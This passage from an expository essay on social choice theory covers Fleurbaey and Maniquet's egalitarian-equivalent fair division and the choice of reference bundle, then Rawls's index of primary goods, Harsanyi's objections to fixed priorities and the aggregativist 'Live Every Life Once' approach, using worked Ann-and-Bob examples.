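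4. Ann and Bob both prefer *W* to *Z*, so moving back to *W* is an improvement.

The total supply changes between *X* and *Y* and again between *Z* and *W*. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that such a cycle cannot arise when two people divide a fixed supply, but it can with three or more. The cycle remains even if one principle takes priority and the other applies only when the first doesn't rank the two options.

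The contradiction arises because someone can have more of every good than another person and still have mostly goods they value little. In *X*, Bob has more of both goods than Ann, but he has mostly apples, which he values little. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's ranking avoids the cycle by rejecting both transfers. The lowest number is 7 in *W* and *Y* but 6.5 in *X* and *Z*, so each transfer takes too much from the giver.

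We could keep the transfers and reject the Pareto principle instead. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think this may be right when we know little about people's preferences or have an ethical reason to ignore them. For example, black markets in kidneys show how much money poor people would accept for a kidney, but many of us would not want a government to base its policies on that. There is no similar reason to ignore Ann and Bob's preferences for apples and bread.

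Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, shows how much of the original idea we can keep. We can say that a person with more of everything is better off, whatever their tastes, if we limit this claim to a narrow range of bundles, such as multiples of one reference bundle. Someone with nine apples and nine loaves is then always better off than someone with eight of each, but we have to choose the reference bundle.

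### Is the reference bundle arbitrary?

The choice of reference bundle can matter as much as the choice of a welfare scale. If the reference bundle for dividing the 12 apples and 12 loaves is a single apple, the best division gives Ann all the apples and 7.2 loaves, and Bob gets the other 4.8 loaves. Each likes their share as much as 14.4 apples. If the reference bundle is a single loaf, Bob gets all the loaves and 7.2 apples, and Ann gets the other 4.8 apples.

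However, we have reasons to reject both of these references. When the reference is an apple, Ann gets more of both goods than Bob, who would prefer an equal split. We can prevent this by using a reference bundle with the goods in the same proportions as the total supply. An equal split then gives everyone the same number of copies, so a division that maximises the lowest number must leave everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. Fleurbaey connects this reference to the idea that people have a right to an equal share of resources. If Ann would prefer an equal share to her bundle and Bob would not prefer one to his, we have a reason to say that she is worse off than he is. Nothing comparable supports the assumption in relative utilitarianism that everyone's best option is worth 1.

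The drawback is that the ranking now depends on the total supply. Suppose there are 12 apples and 12 loaves. The first option gives Ann all the apples and Bob all the loaves, and each likes their share as much as 75 percent of the total supply. The second option moves two of the loaves to Ann, which lowers Bob's figure to 62.5 percent, so the first option ranks higher. If there are 12 more apples that neither option uses, Ann has the lowest figure in both options. Her figure is 43 percent in the first and 45 percent in the second, so the second now ranks higher.

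Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that this dependence is unavoidable for any ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and puts these egalitarian-equivalent divisions first. The same is true of rankings whose top divisions are those people would reach by trading from equal incomes. Using a fixed reference bundle avoids the dependence but no longer guarantees an equal share. Unused options also change the ranking under relative utilitarianism, as we saw, but here the change has a rationale, because the size of an equal share depends on how much there is to share.

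Some goods, such as health, cannot be divided equally. One solution is to take good health as the reference and work out each person's equivalent income, which is the income that, with good health, would be exactly as good for them as their actual income and health. Suppose Ann earns £30,000 but has chronic pain, and would give up £10,000 to be rid of it. Bob is healthy, earns £22,000, and would put up with the same pain for an extra £6,000. Ann's equivalent income is £20,000 and Bob's is £22,000, so Ann is worse off. If chronic pain were the reference instead, Ann's equivalent income would be £30,000 and Bob's would be £28,000, so Bob would be worse off.

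Good health is a better reference than pain. With pain as the reference, two healthy people with the same income would count as unequally well off if one dreaded pain more, although neither is in pain. This argument settles only one case, and Fleurbaey still lists the choice of references among the open questions. Researchers have also made limited use of equivalent income, mainly because it requires detailed data on people's preferences, according to a working paper described in the Paris School of Economics' profile *Marc Fleurbaey*.

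### Absolute priority again

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's ranking considers only the person with the fewest copies, so it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. A modest transfer principle makes it difficult to weaken this priority by adding up transformed numbers of copies, as prioritarians do with welfare.

Suppose we approve a transfer only when there is no bundle that both people would find exactly as good as their own. This condition avoids the earlier cycle, because it excludes cases where the richer person merely has the wrong goods. Now suppose Ann has 10 apples and Bob has 120.

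1. Ann likes 10 apples as much as 30 loaves, and Bob likes 120 apples as much as 40 loaves. Replacing their apples with these loaves therefore makes no difference to either of them.
2. Bob gives Ann one loaf, so she has 31 and he has 39. By the transfer principle, this is an improvement.
3. Ann likes 31 loaves as much as 10⅓ apples, and Bob likes 39 loaves as much as 117 apples. Changing back again makes no difference to either of them.

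Taking three apples from Bob to give Ann a third of an apple must therefore be an improvement. The more their tastes differ, the more the principle lets us take from Bob for the same gain to Ann. Fleurbaey reports that, in general, the Pareto principle, this transfer principle and a mild form of independence together require absolute priority for the worst-off. To avoid that priority, he suggests either approving fewer transfers or letting the ranking depend on more information about the whole population. The second option would violate separability.

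So fair division doesn't need a welfare scale, but it still needs a reference bundle and a decision about how much priority to give people with small shares. Its advantage is that we can argue about the reference bundle by looking at the divisions it leads to, without guessing what anyone feels.

### Rawls's index

Rawls compares people by their primary goods, which he thinks they need whatever their aims in life. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and self-respect. His principles apply in a fixed order. Equal basic liberties come first, followed by fair equality of opportunity and then the difference principle, which requires inequalities in goods such as income and authority to benefit the least advantaged.

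The difference principle requires an index that combines these goods. Suppose clerks have an income of 30 and 2 units of authority, while supervisors have an income of 20 and 10 units of authority. If a unit of authority counts as much as a unit of income, supervisors are worse off, with a total of 30 against the clerks' 32. If authority counts twice as much, clerks are worse off, with 34 against the supervisors' 40.

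Rawls replies that we need exact weights only for the least advantaged group, and that we should ask which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates. In the example, however, we cannot tell which group is the least advantaged until we have the weights. Rawls thinks the group is often easy to identify in practice, because better-off people frequently have more of every good.

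Fleurbaey shows that even this simplification conflicts with respect for people's preferences. Ann's and Bob's tastes again provide an example:

- Ann with 2 apples and 10 loaves is better off than Bob with 1 apple and 9 loaves, because she has more of both.
- Bob is better off with 1 apple and 9 loaves than with 10 apples and 2 loaves, because he prefers the first bundle.
- Bob with 10 apples and 2 loaves is better off than Ann with 9 apples and 1 loaf, because he has more of both.
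- Ann is better off with 9 apples and 1 loaf than with 2 apples and 10 loaves, because she prefers the first bundle.

It follows that Ann with 2 apples and 10 loaves is better off than she is with exactly the same goods.

Arrow complained that weighting primary goods is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". The philosopher Richard Arneson turned the complaint into a dilemma. An index with the same weights for everyone imposes one view of the good life on people who reject it. An index that follows each person's own preferences seems to become a measure of welfare, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

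Fleurbaey proves that the dilemma holds for anyone who accepts a version of independence that lets us compare two people only by how satisfied each is with what they have. Egalitarian equivalence escapes the dilemma by giving up that condition. The number of copies of the reference bundle follows each person's preferences but does not measure their satisfaction. This approach also fits Rawls's view that choosing an index is "a moral and practical problem" and not a scientific one. But Rawls would then have to choose a reference bundle of primary goods, and the idea of an equal share is less helpful for authority, since not everyone can be in charge.

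### Harsanyi against fixed priorities

Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance that hides their social position and personal characteristics. He argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi asks a similar question but assumes that people would have an equal chance of occupying each position and would maximise their expected utility.

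In his chapter of the book edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Harsanyi calls Rawls's rule for choosing irrational because it requires us to act as if the worst will always happen. He argues that anyone who followed it in daily life could not cross a quiet country road. But someone can cross roads and still refuse to gamble on the basic structure of their society, where the worst result might be a lifetime without rights. Harsanyi's example shows that the rule is bad for everyday risks, but not that it is bad for choosing a society's basic structure.

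Harsanyi's policy examples are more relevant. Suppose a government spends a small part of its tax revenue on classical music, which well-off people greatly enjoy and poor people mostly ignore. Absolute priority for the least advantaged would forbid this spending, however little they would lose from it. Harsanyi thinks this makes the priority too extreme.

He also warns that the redistribution Rawls's theory requires could cause serious economic damage and even civil war. The book's editors reply that economists have often used maximin to study taxes without getting extreme results. Very high taxes discourage work and so leave less to give to the poor. In the formula for top tax rates discussed earlier, giving the highest earners no weight gives a rate of 57 percent, not 100.

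Harsanyi also objects to the priority of liberty. People sign contracts that restrict their freedom in return for money, and they support regulations that restrict everyone's freedom in the hope of greater prosperity. He concludes that neither liberty nor economic gains can have absolute priority over the other. Rawls can answer that he gives priority only to basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and only once a society is fairly prosperous. An ordinary employment contract does not threaten those liberties.

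A small restriction on a basic liberty is a better test. Suppose a prosperous country could pay for a new hospital by closing its polling stations an hour early, which would prevent a few people from voting. If this counts as a restriction on the right to vote, a strict order of priority forbids it, however many lives the hospital would save. A defender could say that closing early regulates the right without restricting it. But they would then have to decide how early is too early, which brings back the weighing that the strict order was supposed to make unnecessary.

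Harsanyi himself gives moral duties absolute priority over personal interests, so he cannot object to absolute priorities as such. His case against Rawls therefore depends on the examples.

### Living everyone's life

*Aggregative principles of social justice*, the first post in the LessWrong series, describes aggregativism, an approach that does not require a social welfare function. Under one version, Live Every Life Once, a planner should choose as if they were going to live the life of every past, present and future person, one after another. The post presents this version in the words of the philosopher William MacAskill.

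We apply this to two outcomes by joining all the lives in each outcome end to end and asking which sequence a self-interested person would choose. In the three-person example from the start, A = (90, 5, 5) becomes one splendid life and two poor ones, while B = (30, 30, 30) becomes three modest lives. The planner does not have to score the lives or choose a formula for combining the scores, because the imagined person's choice replaces both steps. In other versions, the person does not live the lives in sequence but has an equal chance of being anyone, as in Harsanyi, or is completely uncertain about who they will be, as in Rawls.

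The series argues that any adequate function for ranking whole societies would be too complicated to write down. A planner who maximised a slightly wrong function might also do terrible things. Aggregativism never recommends an act that no person would choose, whatever they stood to gain. This limit could protect some rights without a separate side-rule. But the planner imagines living billions of lives, so the stakes are far higher than any that real people face. Someone who would never torture a stranger for money might do it to escape a million years of misery, in which case the limit would protect nobody.

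Aggregativism is also more vulnerable than most theories to Rawls's objection about ignoring the distinction between persons. A planner who follows this method has to treat society as one large person, while a utilitarian can defend summing welfare without doing so.

If the imagined person values a sequence of lives by adding up the value of each, the method gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum. But real people tend to care less about the distant future. If the person discounts each year by 1 percent relative to the year before, and each life lasts 80 years, the second life counts about 45 percent as much as the first, and the third about 20 percent.

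| Outcome, in the order lived | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| 90, then 5, then 5 | 93.3 |
| 30, then 30, then 30 | 49.6 |
| 5, then 5, then 90 | 25.6 |

A ranks above B if the splendid life comes first and below B if it comes last, so the method violates anonymity. MacAskill settles the ranking by putting the lives in order of birth, but if the chooser discounts what comes later, people get less weight the later they are born.

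The method can even violate the Pareto principle. People who like things to improve over time might choose a life at 96 followed by one at 96.5 over a life at 99 followed by one at 97. If these lives belong to two different people, both are worse off in the improving sequence.

The author's own main objection is that aggregativism carries human irrationality into the planner's choices. If the imagined person's preferences form a cycle, the planner's will too. Someone could then exploit the planner by offering a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together return the planner to the starting point, minus whatever the planner paid for them. The planner's choice may also depend on how we describe the options or which others we list with them. The experiment on similar harms suggests that such mistakes are common when people choose between treating different groups of patients,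 which is the kind of choice a planner faces.

The author replies that people usually manage well enough despite these faults, and that we could also imagine a wiser chooser who is free of them. But we could improve the chooser in many ways, and each might lead to different policies. The more we improve the chooser, the less reason we have to trust the result as a human judgement, so the author prefers to keep the imagined person realistic. A planner must then either add a side-rule to correct the person's impatience or let that impatience determine how much each life counts.
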